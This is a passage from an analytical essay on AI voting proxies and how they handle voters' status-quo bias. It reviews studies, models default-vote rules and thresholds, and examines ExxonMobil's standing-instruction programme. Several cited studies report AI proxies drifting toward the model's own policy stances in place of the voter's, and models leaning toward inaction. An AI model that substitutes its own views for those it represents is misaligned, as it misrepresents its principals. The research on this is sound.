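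A voter's endorsed caution could be just as indefinite. The first bus voter may never have considered how much better than the present a change should be, and 1 unit and 3 units might both fit everything she cares about. In that case, a proxy that reports e = 1 has decided for her, however good its data. Thoma sees two possible responses for economists. They can accept that some options have no ranking, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or they can judge people's welfare by an outside standard and defer less to people's own views. A proxy that used an outside standard would move towards the trustee model.

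Infante and colleagues see a more modest role for corrected preferences. They discuss how doctors could choose for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers were inconsistent. The doctors would estimate how strongly the patient weighed losses and misjudged probabilities, set both to neutral and calculate a choice. Infante and colleagues accept this as "regularisation", a way of tidying data so that a decision-maker can use it, provided nobody claims to have found what the patient really wanted. A proxy could tidy its principal's votes in the same way, but it should then tell her that the result is a calculation and not her hidden opinion. Infante and colleagues also suggest that citizens who know their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices, as a copying proxy would.

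### What a proxy could estimate for one person

Even the total pull of the status quo is much easier to measure in a city than in one voter. In the invented survey, support for the new network was 25 points higher when it was already running. With 500 people in each half, that gap has a margin of error of about 6 points.

Suppose a single principal answers 40 questions about different proposals, and in half of them the proposal is already in force. Even if her choices show the same 25-point gap, she might have no bias, because the margin of error is about 30 points. She would have to answer about 1,000 questions to match the survey's precision. Asking her each question under both frames would give more information per question, but she might remember her first answer and repeat it.

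Some effects are therefore too small for a proxy to detect in one person's record. Augenblick and Nicholson needed a whole county's results over ten years to detect the effect of ballot position. A proxy could use their estimate and assume that its principal tires like the average voter, or start with an estimate for people like her and adjust it as she answers more questions. Either method works reasonably well for fatigue, which nearly everyone would disown. Both are much riskier for the split between e and u, because the two bus voters could be neighbours of the same age, party and income.

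A proxy can estimate how one person would vote and test that estimate against her own answers. It can show her both versions of a question and see whether she changes her answer. It can also ask her how much better than the status quo a change must be for her to support it, though she may be able to give only a range.

A correcting proxy can often decide how to vote from a rough range for how much caution its principal endorses. Suppose the first bus voter's answers suggest that her endorsed caution is somewhere between 1 and 3 units. If the proxy has estimated the net gains correctly, it can vote yes on the plan with a net gain of 4, which is above the whole range, and no on a plan with a net gain of 0.5, which is below it. On a plan with a net gain of 2, the vote depends on exactly how much caution she endorses, which she hasn't settled and which more data about her past choices won't settle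 for her.

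## What AI proxies do with the bias now

A proxy that can't tell how much caution its principal endorses still has to vote, so its model has to apply some threshold for supporting change. The model might copy the principal's bias, erase it, or replace it with a tendency of its own.

Suppose a model applies the same rule to every voter, whatever their profile contains, and votes yes only when the net gain is more than 2. The bus plan has a net gain of 4, so the model votes yes for the first voter, which looks like a successful correction. But it also votes yes for the second, who would reject the plan both on an ordinary day and after long reflection. To tell whether a proxy has corrected a person's bias or replaced their judgment with the model's default stance, researchers have to compare the proxy's votes with both the person's own votes and that default.

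### Delegates and trustees

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. Four models then voted on behalf of these voters on ten contested issues, such as immigration and the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination. Each issue had two opposing statements.

The researchers first recorded each model's default stance by asking whether it would support the proposal and whether the policy would benefit society. In the delegate condition, the model read a person's biography and predicted their vote. In the trustee condition, it rated how well off the person would be, from 0 to 100, if the proposal passed and if it failed. The researchers used five wordings of the delegate prompt and six of the trustee prompt because small differences in phrasing can change a model's answers.

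The trustee scores came in two versions. In the discounting version, the model scores six five-year periods, and the total for each outcome is

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In the other version, the model gives one short-term and one long-term score, and the total is

U(α) = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long

The higher total decides the vote. The weight α runs from 0 to 1 in both versions, but its meaning is nearly opposite. In the discounting version, α = 1 counts all thirty years equally and α = 0 counts only the first five. In the short/long version, α = 1 counts only the short term and α = 0 only the long term. Fulay and colleagues average the two versions in their results, which makes sense only if one of the scales is reversed.

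One example is Maria, an imaginary Republican who cares for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored a yes vote 55 for the short term and 70 for the long term, and a no vote 75 and 50. If α is the weight on the short term, yes totals 70 − 15α and no totals 50 + 25α, so the trustee votes yes whenever α is below 0.5. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no.

One reason Claude gave for the high short-term score for "no" was that Maria would avoid disruption if nothing changed. That disruption is a real cost of change, c. A trustee that looks mainly at the long term gives it little weight, so the trustee will lean towards change even for a voter with no status-quo bias. This can be a useful correction for people who exaggerate temporary burdens. But someone who couldn't afford the first two years of a reform has a good reason to vote "no" that the long-term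 score may leave out.

### Trustees that vote like the model

On the contested issues, trustees that favoured the long term usually agreed with the model's default stance more often than delegates did:

| Votes on contested issues | Delegate agrees with default | Long-term trustee agrees with default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
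| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic voters, all models | 92% | 86% |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank from 73 points to 24. A good trustee would produce some convergence, since people with opposed politics can have similar interests. But there is no expert consensus on which vote on these issues serves a person best, and the votes moved towards the answers the models gave when they weren't representing a voter. Support for more immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%.

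On issues where experts agree, trustees generally moved towards the experts' view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. The models' default stances almost always matched the experts' view, so the results don't show whether the trustees reasoned well about each voter or just moved towards the default. GPT-4o mini, however, agreed with experts less often as a trustee. It voted yes for nearly every voter both on raising tariffs and on keeping them low.

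The experiment tests trusteeship in general, not status-quo bias. Fulay and colleagues didn't vary which policy was in force, so they couldn't measure how much being the status quo affected a policy's votes. The default stances included support for large changes, such as universal healthcare, and for existing policies, such as fluoride in the water supply. A shift towards those stances would therefore appear to correct status-quo bias on healthcare but show it on fluoride.

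The voters were also imaginary, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted real votes or the trustees served real interests. The models are now several generations old. Fulay and colleagues found larger shifts in the bigger model from each company, so the problem may persist in current models, and the test is worth repeating on them.

### Digital twins and their humans

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a study with real people, also found that the model's own tendencies often outweigh the person's. A language model received each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, on topics from personality to economic preferences. The participant and this "digital twin" then answered the same new questions. The project covered 19 studies, 164 outcomes and 1,784 people, and most of its results come from GPT-4.1.

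The average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of accuracy that gives partial credit for near misses. The same model scored 73.4% with no information about the person, and random answers scored 62.9%. With all answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed from the uninformed model's by 0.175 on average and from their own humans' by 0.252.

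Part of the problem is that people are hard to predict from this kind of data. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's answers to the question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Switching to other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't help much either. The best correlation was 0.23, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off. A voting proxy could do better with its principal's past votes, which these twins didn't have, but the correlations were lower than average for political questions.

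The twins were also more rational and better informed than the people they represented. They answered factual questions about hidden fees almost perfectly. The people showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option draws people to the option that beats it, but the twins didn't. If a voting proxy behaves like this, it may drop the part of its principal's caution that comes from not knowing the facts, even though nobody asked it to correct anything.

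One of the 19 studies comes close to testing status-quo bias. It gave 600 people and their twins two decisions in which one option was already in place. In the first, participants had either a green energy supplier or a cheaper one and could switch. People were more likely to choose green energy when they already had it, but the twins showed no clear effect. In the second, participants either were or weren't already organ donors. People showed no clear effect, but the twins showed a strong one, with 88% of twins who were already donors staying donors, compared with 61% of people.

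The twins showed a status-quo bias on the organ-donation question that their humans lacked, but did not show the bias their humans had on the energy question. The organ-donation question came word for word from a famous 2003 experiment. Peng and colleagues suggest that the experiment was in the model's training data and that the model reproduced the expected result. The energy question was less familiar because the researchers had changed the company names.

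Ordinary accuracy scores wouldn't have revealed this. The twins matched 69% of individual choices about energy, where they missed the bias, and 58% about organ donation. Expert judgment isn't a good substitute for testing. Peng and colleagues asked 68 respondents, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five experiments. The uncertainty range around their average prediction included the true effect on people in all five experiments, but the true effect on twins in only two.

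### The 1988 scenarios again

Other researchers have found that models can reproduce status-quo bias quite well. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, had 1,648 people make decisions through a chatbot. Three of the six decisions came from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's status-quo experiments: a safety budget, an investment and a choice of college job. Before deciding, some participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had a more demanding conversation that described performers in terms of one another, so they had to keep track of each one's pay, ratings and number of shows.

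The demanding conversation strengthened some of the biases. The researchers then had language models predict each participant's choice from that person's demographic details and conversation. Accuracy varied between decisions, but the predictions showed the same biases as the participants' choices and the same effect of mental load. The GPT-4 family copied human bias better than GPT-5 did, so newer models aren't necessarily better at this. A companion study of 1,100 people, *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), also found that GPT-4 and GPT-5 models reproduced the human pattern closely.

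These results suggest that a builder could make a proxy copy the effects of tiredness. But the scenarios are nearly forty years old and much discussed, so the models may have recognised them, as the twins probably recognised the organ-donation question. Reproducing a group's average bias is also easier than finding out which members have it. A model could match the average by giving every principal the same moderate pull towards the status quo, but it would then misrepresent both bus voters.

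### Models that favour inaction

When models answer moral questions for themselves, some show omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on 13 pairs of moral scenarios and found that the models favoured inaction more than people did.

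*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 218 pairs. In one pair, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down if the driver asks. In the second, the friend is about to do it unless the driver objects. A model that answers no to both asking and objecting lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second, so it seems to prefer inaction whatever the outcome.

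The eight models in the main test chose inaction in both versions of a pair at rates from 6% to 55%. In a supplementary test of newer and larger models, the rate was 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12% for Grok 4.3. These figures overstate how often the problem occurs, because Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which moral theories disagree. The eight main models averaged 30% on the selected pairs and about 17% on a random sample of all the pairs the researchers had written. Some models leaned toward action instead, including Grok 4.3, which chose to act in both versions of 15% of the pairs, compared with 12% for inaction.

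Lee and colleagues also tried a remedy that resembles the reversal test. They had the model give a tentative answer, imagine the same situation with the default reversed, and answer again. This raised the average rate of inaction from 30% to 57%. They suggest that a model that commits itself early may rationalise its answer. Telling a proxy to run the reversal test on itself could therefore make the bias worse. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before any answer cut the rate of inaction to 14%, but the share of pairs in which models acted both times rose from 6% to 14%.

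Favouring inaction differs from favouring the status quo. A model that always favoured keeping the deer alive because it is alive now would not ask the friend to act in the first version and would stop the friend in the other. Lee and colleagues would count those answers as consistent. On a ballot, where marking no is also an action, omission bias would push a proxy towards the status quo only if the model treated a no vote as inaction.

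### A pull towards the word "no"

In the deer scenarios, inaction always means answering no, so a model that just tends to produce the word "no" would appear to prefer inaction. Cheung and colleagues had already found that models often give the same answer when asked if they approve of an action as when asked if they oppose it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigates the cause with 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

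A yes-or-no answer combines a judgment, a word and a position on the page. Huang separated them by asking whether models approved or opposed, and by printing yes first or no first. Each model gets a score for its lean towards yes or no, where −1 is the strongest possible pull towards no. If d₁ is the score with yes printed first and d₂ the score with no printed first, then

word effect = (d₁ + d₂)/2

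position effect = (d₁ − d₂)/2

Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning mode off, scored −0.91 with "yes" printed first. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so its score with "no" printed first would be about −0.49. The model favored a particular word and position, but Huang found no clear sign that it preferred to reject things.

Several newer models showed a different lean when Huang had them answer with neutral labels, such as A and B, and varied which label stood for approval. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna had shown almost no lean in the ordinary test, but with neutral labels it leaned towards the affirmative answer by +0.42, whichever label stood for it. More reasoning reduced this to +0.22. So answer order and wording explain the largest leans towards no, but not every lean that Huang found.

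Something similar may affect answers to policy questions. In Fulay and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet by default rejected both of two opposing statements on four issues. It disagreed that prison terms for violent crime should be longer, and also that they are already sufficient and should probably fall. Someone attached to present sentences might answer that way. But it also rejected both raising the minimum wage and keeping or lowering it. Attachment to the status quo can't explain that pair, because the second answer rejects keeping the wage where it is.

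Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral choices. A proxy can avoid much of this effect by writing its decision in a sentence, such as "keep the old bus network", and having a second model record the vote. When Huang tried this with moral dilemmas, two recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite decisions.

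*Generative AI voting* (2026) simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections and found that AI-generated choices were less consistent on complex ballots that record preferences among many options than on simple majority ballots. That is mildly encouraging for yes-or-no measures, but the study's main findings concern ballot formats and counting methods. Even close agreement with human votes wouldn't show whether the AI had preserved or changed voters' status-quo bias.

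### Why the net direction is unclear

These tendencies push in different directions on a measure where yes means change:

| Tendency | Where it appeared | Likely effect on a proxy's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and reasoning more than the principal | Peng and colleagues | Probably more votes for change |
| Drifting towards the model's default stance | Fulay and colleagues, Peng and colleagues | Depends on the policy |
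| Preferring inaction | Cheung and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | More votes for the status quo, if the model treats no as inaction |
| Being drawn to the word "no" | Huang, in some models | More votes for the status quo |
| Being drawn to the affirmative answer | Huang, in several newer models | More votes for change |

Nobody can add these effects up, because researchers measured them on different models and scales, and most of the questions had nothing to do with ballots. Even one model's lean can change with its reasoning setting or the wording of a ballot measure. For example, a pull towards yes favours the status quo if the measure asks voters to keep an existing law.

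For a single principal, these errors can cancel out or add up. Suppose a proxy removes the first bus voter's 4 units of unendorsed bias, but the model's own bias towards no adds 2 units to the gain it requires, so it requires a net gain of more than 3. It votes yes on the plan with a net gain of 4, as she would on reflection, but wrongly votes no on one with a net gain of 2.5. If a software update then biases the model towards yes by 2 units instead, the proxy requires only a net gain of more than −1. The update alone would change its vote on some measures, and it could vote for a plan that leaves her worse off.

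### The missing experiment

There seems to be no published test of status-quo bias in a personalised voting proxy. Researchers could build such a test from existing methods. They might recruit 600 voters, build each a proxy from survey answers and past votes, and write 24 proposals about an invented city so that none could be in a model's training data. Each proposal would offer two policies, A and B, with free switching between them.

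As in Pilli and Nallur's companion study, each proposal would come in three versions, with policy A, policy B, or neither in force. Each voter would see eight proposals in each version, assigned at random. Her proxy would read the same versions and predict her votes. The model would also vote with no profile, to show its default stance, and again with a stranger's profile.

The measure of bias is the gap between support for A when A is in force and support for A when B is. Suppose 60% of people choose A when it is in force and 40% when B is. The proxies' results could then look like one of these:

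| What the proxies do | Choose A when A is in force | Choose A when B is in force | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the bias | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Erase it | 50% | 50% | None |
| Replace it with a default stance that favours A | 75% | 75% | None |
| Replace it with a stronger pull of the model's own | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

With 4,800 human answers for each version, the margin of error on the human gap would be about 2 points, or somewhat more because answers from the same person tend to be similar.

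A matching gap of 20 points wouldn't prove that the proxies had copied their voters, since the model might have a status-quo bias of that size itself. If the gap stayed the same when the proxies were given strangers' profiles, it would probably come from the model's own bias or from its assumptions about people in general. Researchers could also use half of the proposals to sort voters into a more biased and a less biased group. If the proxies were copying individuals, those of the more biased group would show a larger gap on the other half.

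To test correction as well, the researchers could bring the voters back a few weeks later and show them the same proposals with the other policy as the status quo. Each voter would then see any conflicting answers she gave side by side and decide whether to change either, as in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment. The researchers would judge a copying proxy by her original answers and a correcting proxy by her revised ones. If she left a conflict unresolved, they could not use either answer to judge correction.

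The experiment would also need to vary the form of the answer. In half of the proxies' runs, "yes" would mean changing the policy, and in the other half it would mean keeping it. Some proxies would write out their decisions instead of answering yes or no. If the gap shrank or disappeared in the written decisions, at least part of the apparent status-quo bias would have come from the answer format.

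## What each view implies for a status-quo default

Even a well-tested proxy will sometimes have too little evidence of its principal's view on a measure, and its designer has to decide how it votes then. A status-quo default, which votes to keep current policy, adds votes to one side, though it seems cautious and would spare the principal many questions on a ballot of thirty measures. Copying the principal's bias, correcting it and leaving that choice to the principal each justify the default only under certain conditions, so none of the three supports it as a blanket rule.

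### When copying supports the default

Under descriptive fidelity, an unsure proxy should vote no only if its principal probably would. Suppose a proxy has no evidence of its principal's views on water bonds, but its records show that she votes no on 7 unfamiliar measures in 10. Its best guess is no, which will be right about 70% of the time. Her neighbour votes yes on 7 unfamiliar measures in 10 because he trusts whoever drafted them. Defaulting to no would misrepresent him about 70% of the time, so a faithful default for him would be yes.

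Other voters skip measures they don't recognise. If a voter leaves half of all unfamiliar measures blank, votes no on 30% and yes on 20%, a copying proxy should leave such a measure blank. A proxy that can only answer yes or no would pick no and fail to match the voter 70% of the time.

Voters as a whole don't vote no consistently enough to justify the rule either. A proxy that always voted no would be on the losing side of about two-thirds of the measures that American legislatures put to voters, though it would do better on citizen initiatives. Even a crude default based on who proposed the measure would probably copy a typical voter better.

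Shareholder voting gives some idea of how much a fixed rule misses. Several large asset managers let investors pick a standing policy, such as one based on sustainability or religious values, that determines how the manager votes for them. The Ash Center's *How Well Do Voting Choice Policies Represent Investor Preferences?* describes research by Pablo Montagnes, Zachary Peskowitz and Suhas Sridharan, who asked 3,485 people about issues such as net-zero targets and independent board chairs, then compared the answers with 14 of these policies. On average, even the closest policy matched a stockholder's answers only 76.7% of the time.

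That figure leaves out issues on which people were unsure. Those are the issues a default is for, so the figure can't be used to judge how well a default would do. The researchers also found that adding one simple policy, siding with the majority on each issue, would improve the match substantially. If the aim is to copy voters, voting as most people like the principal would is therefore probably a better default than voting no, though it still misrepresents principals who differ from most people like them.

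### How sure a correcting proxy should be

A correcting proxy can make two kinds of mistake. It can vote for a change that its principal would reject on reflection, or against one that she would approve. Let p be the chance that she would approve. Count a wrong refusal as a loss of 1 and a wrong change as a loss of L. Voting yes then has an expected loss of (1 − p)L, and voting no has an expected loss of p. Yes is the better vote when

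p > (1 − p)L, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L)

| How bad a wrong change is, compared with a wrong refusal (L) | Vote yes when the chance of approval is above |
|---|---|
| Half as bad | 33% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 67% |
| Four times as bad | 80% |
| Nine times as bad | 90% |

If the proxy puts the chance of approval at 60%, it should vote yes when a wrong change and a wrong refusal are equally bad, and no when a wrong change is twice as bad. The table can also be used to find the ratio that a given threshold assumes. A designer whose proxy votes yes only when it is at least 90% sure of approval has assumed, perhaps without realizing it, that a wrong change is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal.

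No single value of L suits a whole ballot. A wrong change is worse when the city can't undo it, as when it sells its bus depots. But some wrong refusals are just as final, as when voters reject a measure to buy the last open land by a river before a developer does. Fernandez and Rodrik argue that wrongly rejected reforms tend to stay rejected, which is also a reason for a smaller L.

L can vary even between versions of the same plan. Suppose the proxy can't tell whether it represents the first bus voter, who endorses 1 unit of caution, or the second, who endorses 5. The plan with a net gain of 4 exceeds the first voter's threshold by 3 units, so she loses 3 units if the proxy wrongly votes no. It falls 1 unit short of the second voter's threshold, so she loses 1 unit if the proxy wrongly votes yes.

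| Net gain of the plan | Loss from a wrong no | Loss from a wrong yes | L | Vote yes if the chance that she is the first voter is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 75% |

A proxy that assigns a 40% probability to representing the first voter should vote yes on the best of these plans and no on the other two. A status-quo default would wrongly reject the best plan because it ignores how much is at stake on each side.

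The calculation treats endorsed caution as a real loss, which fits someone who would lose a bus station she values at 5 units. Her caution is therefore already in the figures, and if the designer also raised L because people are generally cautious, the proxy would count her caution twice.

One vote rarely decides a result, but this doesn't change the threshold, because it reduces the expected harm from both mistakes in the same proportion. It matters more that one company's system may vote for thousands of people and make the same mistake for all of them.

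### How a slight lean becomes a unanimous vote

Suppose 1,000 principals use the same system, and all it knows is that each has a 55% chance of voting no. If they cast their own votes, about 550 would vote no and 450 would vote yes. The system's best guess for each principal is no, so it casts 1,000 no votes.

This system amplifies whichever side is slightly ahead, and nobody designed it to favour the status quo. If each principal had a 55% chance of voting yes, it would cast 1,000 yeses. A status-quo default would still cast 1,000 noes, although most of the principals would have voted yes.

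The system could instead draw each vote at random, with a 55% chance of no. The number of noes would then usually be within about 30 of 550. But each principal's vote would match her own choice only 50.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.55 for both being no, plus 0.45 × 0.45 for both being yes), compared with 55% if the system always chose no.

| How the 1,000 votes are cast | Expected noes | Expected votes that match the principal's own |
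|---|---|---|
| Principals vote for themselves | 550 | 1,000 |
| Proxies choose the likelier vote | 1,000 | 550 |
| Proxies draw at random | 550 | 505 |

A lottery is also hard to defend to the principal, because if she asks why her proxy voted yes on the water bond, it can only truthfully say that it chose at random.

This problem arises in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025), which suggests AI representatives for people who own shares through investment funds. The AI would estimate the probability that each investor supports a proposal. The system could round that probability to a vote for or against, or leave it unrounded, then weight it by the investor's stake and add up the results. The fund could vote its shares in proportion to the total, or vote all of them with the majority.

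These choices matter a great deal when investors are closely divided. Suppose every investor in a fund has a 45% chance of supporting a proposal. If the system keeps these probabilities and the fund votes in proportion, the fund casts 45% of its shares in favour. If the system rounds each probability to a yes or no, or the fund follows the majority, the fund casts no shares in favour. A fund can avoid this amplification by splitting its shares, but a citizen's proxy can't split a single ballot.

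Better information about each person reduces amplification. With data showing that 550 of its principals were each 95% likely to vote no and the other 450 were each 95% likely to vote yes, a system that cast each person's likelier vote would cast 550 noes and be right 95% of the time. A default applies when the system has the least information about individuals, which is also when amplification is worst.

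### Voting no compared with not voting

An unsure proxy can also leave the question blank instead of voting no by default, which makes a large difference when many proxies are unsure. Suppose 40% of all votes cast are default noes. To win more than half the total, a measure needs support from more than 50/60, or about 83%, of the other voters. If the unsure proxies abstain, it needs just over 50% of those other voters.

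If a measure needs a share s of the votes to pass and a share d of the votes are default noes, it needs s/(1 − d) of the remaining votes. Some measures already need more than a simple majority. Florida, for example, requires 60% for amendments to its constitution.

| Default noes as a share of all votes | Support needed from other voters under a simple majority | Under a 60% rule | Under a two-thirds rule |
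|---|---|---|---|
| None | Over 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 10% | Over 56% | 67% | 74% |
| 20% | Over 63% | 75% | 83% |
| 40% | Over 83% | 100% | Impossible |

A supermajority rule already protects the status quo, and the people who adopted it decided by how much. When AI proxies vote no by default, they add protection that no one voted for.

Abstaining can still change a result if the people whose proxies abstain differ from everyone else. Suppose 60 of 100 voters have clear views and 48% of them support a measure, while 60% of the other 40 would support it if they voted. About 53 of the 100 are in favour, so the measure should pass. If the unsure proxies abstain, it fails narrowly with 48%. If they vote no, it gets 29%. Both defaults give the wrong result, but abstention doesn't record votes that most of the unsure voters would never have cast, and supporters would at least see from the close result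 that the measure was worth proposing again.

Under some voting rules, a blank counts as a no. Minnesota requires a constitutional amendment to win a majority of everyone who votes in the election, including those who skip the question. A proxy that takes part in such an election can't stay neutral by leaving the amendment blank, and its principal should know that.

When a vote has a quorum, or minimum turnout, a default vote for the status quo can help overturn it. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if more than half of eligible voters take part. Suppose that out of 1,000 eligible voters, 450 vote for repeal, 20 vote against, and another 100 have proxies that are unsure. If those proxies abstain, turnout is 470, the vote is invalid and the law stays. If they vote no by default to protect the law, turnout reaches 570 and the repeal passes by 450 to 120.

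Companies often separate an abstention's effect on the quorum from its effect on the result. Under the rules in ExxonMobil's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026), abstentions count towards the quorum but not for or against a proposal. An abstaining proxy there would help the meeting go ahead without favouring either side.

### When "no" changes the law

A proxy that defaults to the status quo must also identify which vote keeps current policy, and that isn't always no. If a measure would renew a city's expiring bus tax, a no vote ends the tax and probably cuts the service. A no vote on repealing a law keeps the law, but in a California referendum on a law the legislature has already passed, a no vote strikes it down.

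The status quo is sometimes unclear. California's legislature banned the sale of most flavoured tobacco in 2020, but opponents collected enough signatures to suspend the ban until a vote in November 2022. A yes vote kept the law, while a no vote kept the products on sale. Both sides could have claimed to be defending the status quo, and a proxy that defaults to it would have had to choose between them.

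The designer should therefore define the default by what happens after the vote, and have the proxy write one sentence on what each result would change. This also helps when a model is biased toward the word "no" itself.

Campaigns can exploit a known default. If thousands of proxies vote against change whenever they are unsure, opponents of a measure can win votes by making it harder to understand. If unsure proxies instead vote "no" regardless of what "no" would do, whoever drafts the question can win their votes by wording it so that "no" produces the outcome the drafter wants. Abstention weakens both tactics, because confusing a proxy then removes a vote but doesn't add one to the other side.

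### Standing instructions at ExxonMobil

The view that the principal should choose justifies a status-quo default only if she has authorised it. A voter who tells her proxy "if you can't tell what I'd want, keep things as they are" has authorised it, and the proxy should follow her instruction even if a statistician could guess her votes more accurately. A company that makes the same rule the factory setting doesn't have that permission, since many people never change such settings.

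Shareholders already give standing instructions of this kind. Individual investors own about 38% of ExxonMobil's shares, but only about a quarter of them regularly vote. In September 2025 the company began inviting them to let it vote their shares as its board recommends at every meeting until they withdraw. The idea, sometimes called client directed voting, dates back to at least 2010, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked for views on it, according to the law firm Skadden.

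Wilson (2026) explains in *ExxonMobil’s Retail Voting Programme, Texas Redomicile and the Architecture of Shareholder Disempowerment* that the Commission's rules ordinarily limit such authority to a single annual meeting. The Commission's staff nevertheless said they would not recommend action against the programme. According to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025), the staff relied on several safeguards. Only individual investors can join, and they have to opt in. They can leave, get a reminder every year, and can override the instruction at any meeting by voting themselves.

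Investors can apply the instruction to all matters or exclude contested board elections and major deals such as mergers. By March 2026, investors had enrolled 119 million shares for all matters and 31 million with those exceptions, together about 3.6% of the company.

Following the board usually means keeping the status quo, but not always. At the May 2026 meeting, the board recommended re-electing sitting directors, keeping the same auditor, approving executive pay and rejecting two shareholder proposals for change. But it recommended moving the company's legal home to Texas from New Jersey, where it had been since 1882. On 8 April, seven weeks before the meeting, ExxonMobil cast the votes of investors enrolled for all matters in favour of the move. It didn't vote the other 31 million shares on this item because the move legally involved a merger.

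A status-quo default would have opposed the move. A designer who compared the two rules only on routine items might never notice that they differ. The designer could then tell a principal that her proxy was "cautious" even though it would approve any change the board wanted.

The enrolled shares didn't decide the result. The move passed with 71.2% in favour, and more than 3.6 billion shares were represented at the meeting (ExxonMobil, *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results*, 2026). It passed even though ISS and Glass Lewis, the two main firms that advise investors on votes, had recommended against it (Keel, *ExxonMobil Is Headed Home*, 2026).

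The programme could matter more if it grows. With 150 million shares committed to the board, a proposal that the board opposes needs about 52% of the other votes. Three-quarters of individual investors don't usually vote. If they held three-quarters of the individually owned shares and all enrolled, about 28% of the company's shares would be committed to the board. A proposal it opposed would then need roughly 70% of the other votes, even if all the remaining shares voted.

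The main dispute is over what the investors have agreed to. The New York City Comptroller's Office, acting for a police pension fund, asked shareholders to require more options. Its *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation* argues that the programme assumes investors who join agree with the board on every item. It also cites 2025 data in which individual investors supported environmental and social proposals more than institutions did.

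ExxonMobil replies that participants know what they are joining and can leave as easily as they joined. It argues that state law and the directors' duties prevent the board from asking for votes against its own recommendations. It considers an abstain option unnecessary because investors can abstain by staying out and not voting. It adds that anyone else can set up a rival programme.

The proposal for more options won 23.5% of the vote. The standing instruction applied to this proposal too, so unless owners intervened, the company voted their enrolled shares against giving them more choices. Without those 150 million shares, support would have been only about one percentage point higher. Still, a default shouldn't help decide whether people may have a different default. A company that builds AI proxies could face the same conflict if a ballot measure proposed to regulate them.

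A pension fund has sued Exxon Mobil's board, accusing it of trying to "weaponize retail shareholder apathy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Mobil Shareholder Sues Board Over Automatic Voting Program* (2025). A second fund sued that December. Their argument is mostly about disclosure and American securities law, but apathy also bears on permission. Seward & Kissel's *The Next Move in Retail Shareholder Voting* warns that investors who give a standing instruction may stop following company votes and not know what is on later agendas. Someone who enrolled in 2025 to save time on routine business may not have been thinking of a vote on the company's move to Texas.

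The annual reminder, which includes how the company voted the investor's shares, is a good safeguard against this, and a voting proxy could copy it. The proxy should also offer a choice of fallbacks, which ExxonMobil's programme doesn't. When unsure, it could keep current policy, abstain, follow an organisation the principal trusts, or ask her, and she could pick a different fallback for taxes than for social questions. Unlike a board, the proxy's builder has no duty to recommend one side, so it has no excuse for offering only one fallback.

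### What it costs to ask

Asking the principal fits all three views, but it uses up the attention she wanted to save. The threshold formula can help a proxy decide when a question is worth her time. Suppose a wrong refusal counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong change as a loss of 2. If the chance that she would approve a measure is 95%, the proxy should vote yes, and its expected loss is 0.05 × 2, or 0.1. If the chance is 10%, it should vote no, and its expected loss is again 0.1. At 60% it should still vote no, but its expected loss is 0.6. Asking her about the third measure could therefore prevent six times as much expected loss as asking about either of the others, if the stakes are similar and her answer matches what she would think after reflection.

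On a ballot with thirty measures, the proxy might be unsure about twelve. If each question takes three minutes, asking about all twelve takes 36 minutes, while asking about only the four with the highest expected losses takes 12 minutes. One question can also settle more than one measure. If the ballot has three local transport bonds, the proxy could ask how its principal feels about borrowing for transport before asking about any one bond.

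Fulay and colleagues describe the same trade-off between the time an investor spends teaching an AI representative and how faithfully it votes. They suggest collecting people's reasons as well as their answers, since a reason can apply to proposals nobody has written yet. They also want the representative to explain its votes afterwards, so the investor can correct it before the next meeting.

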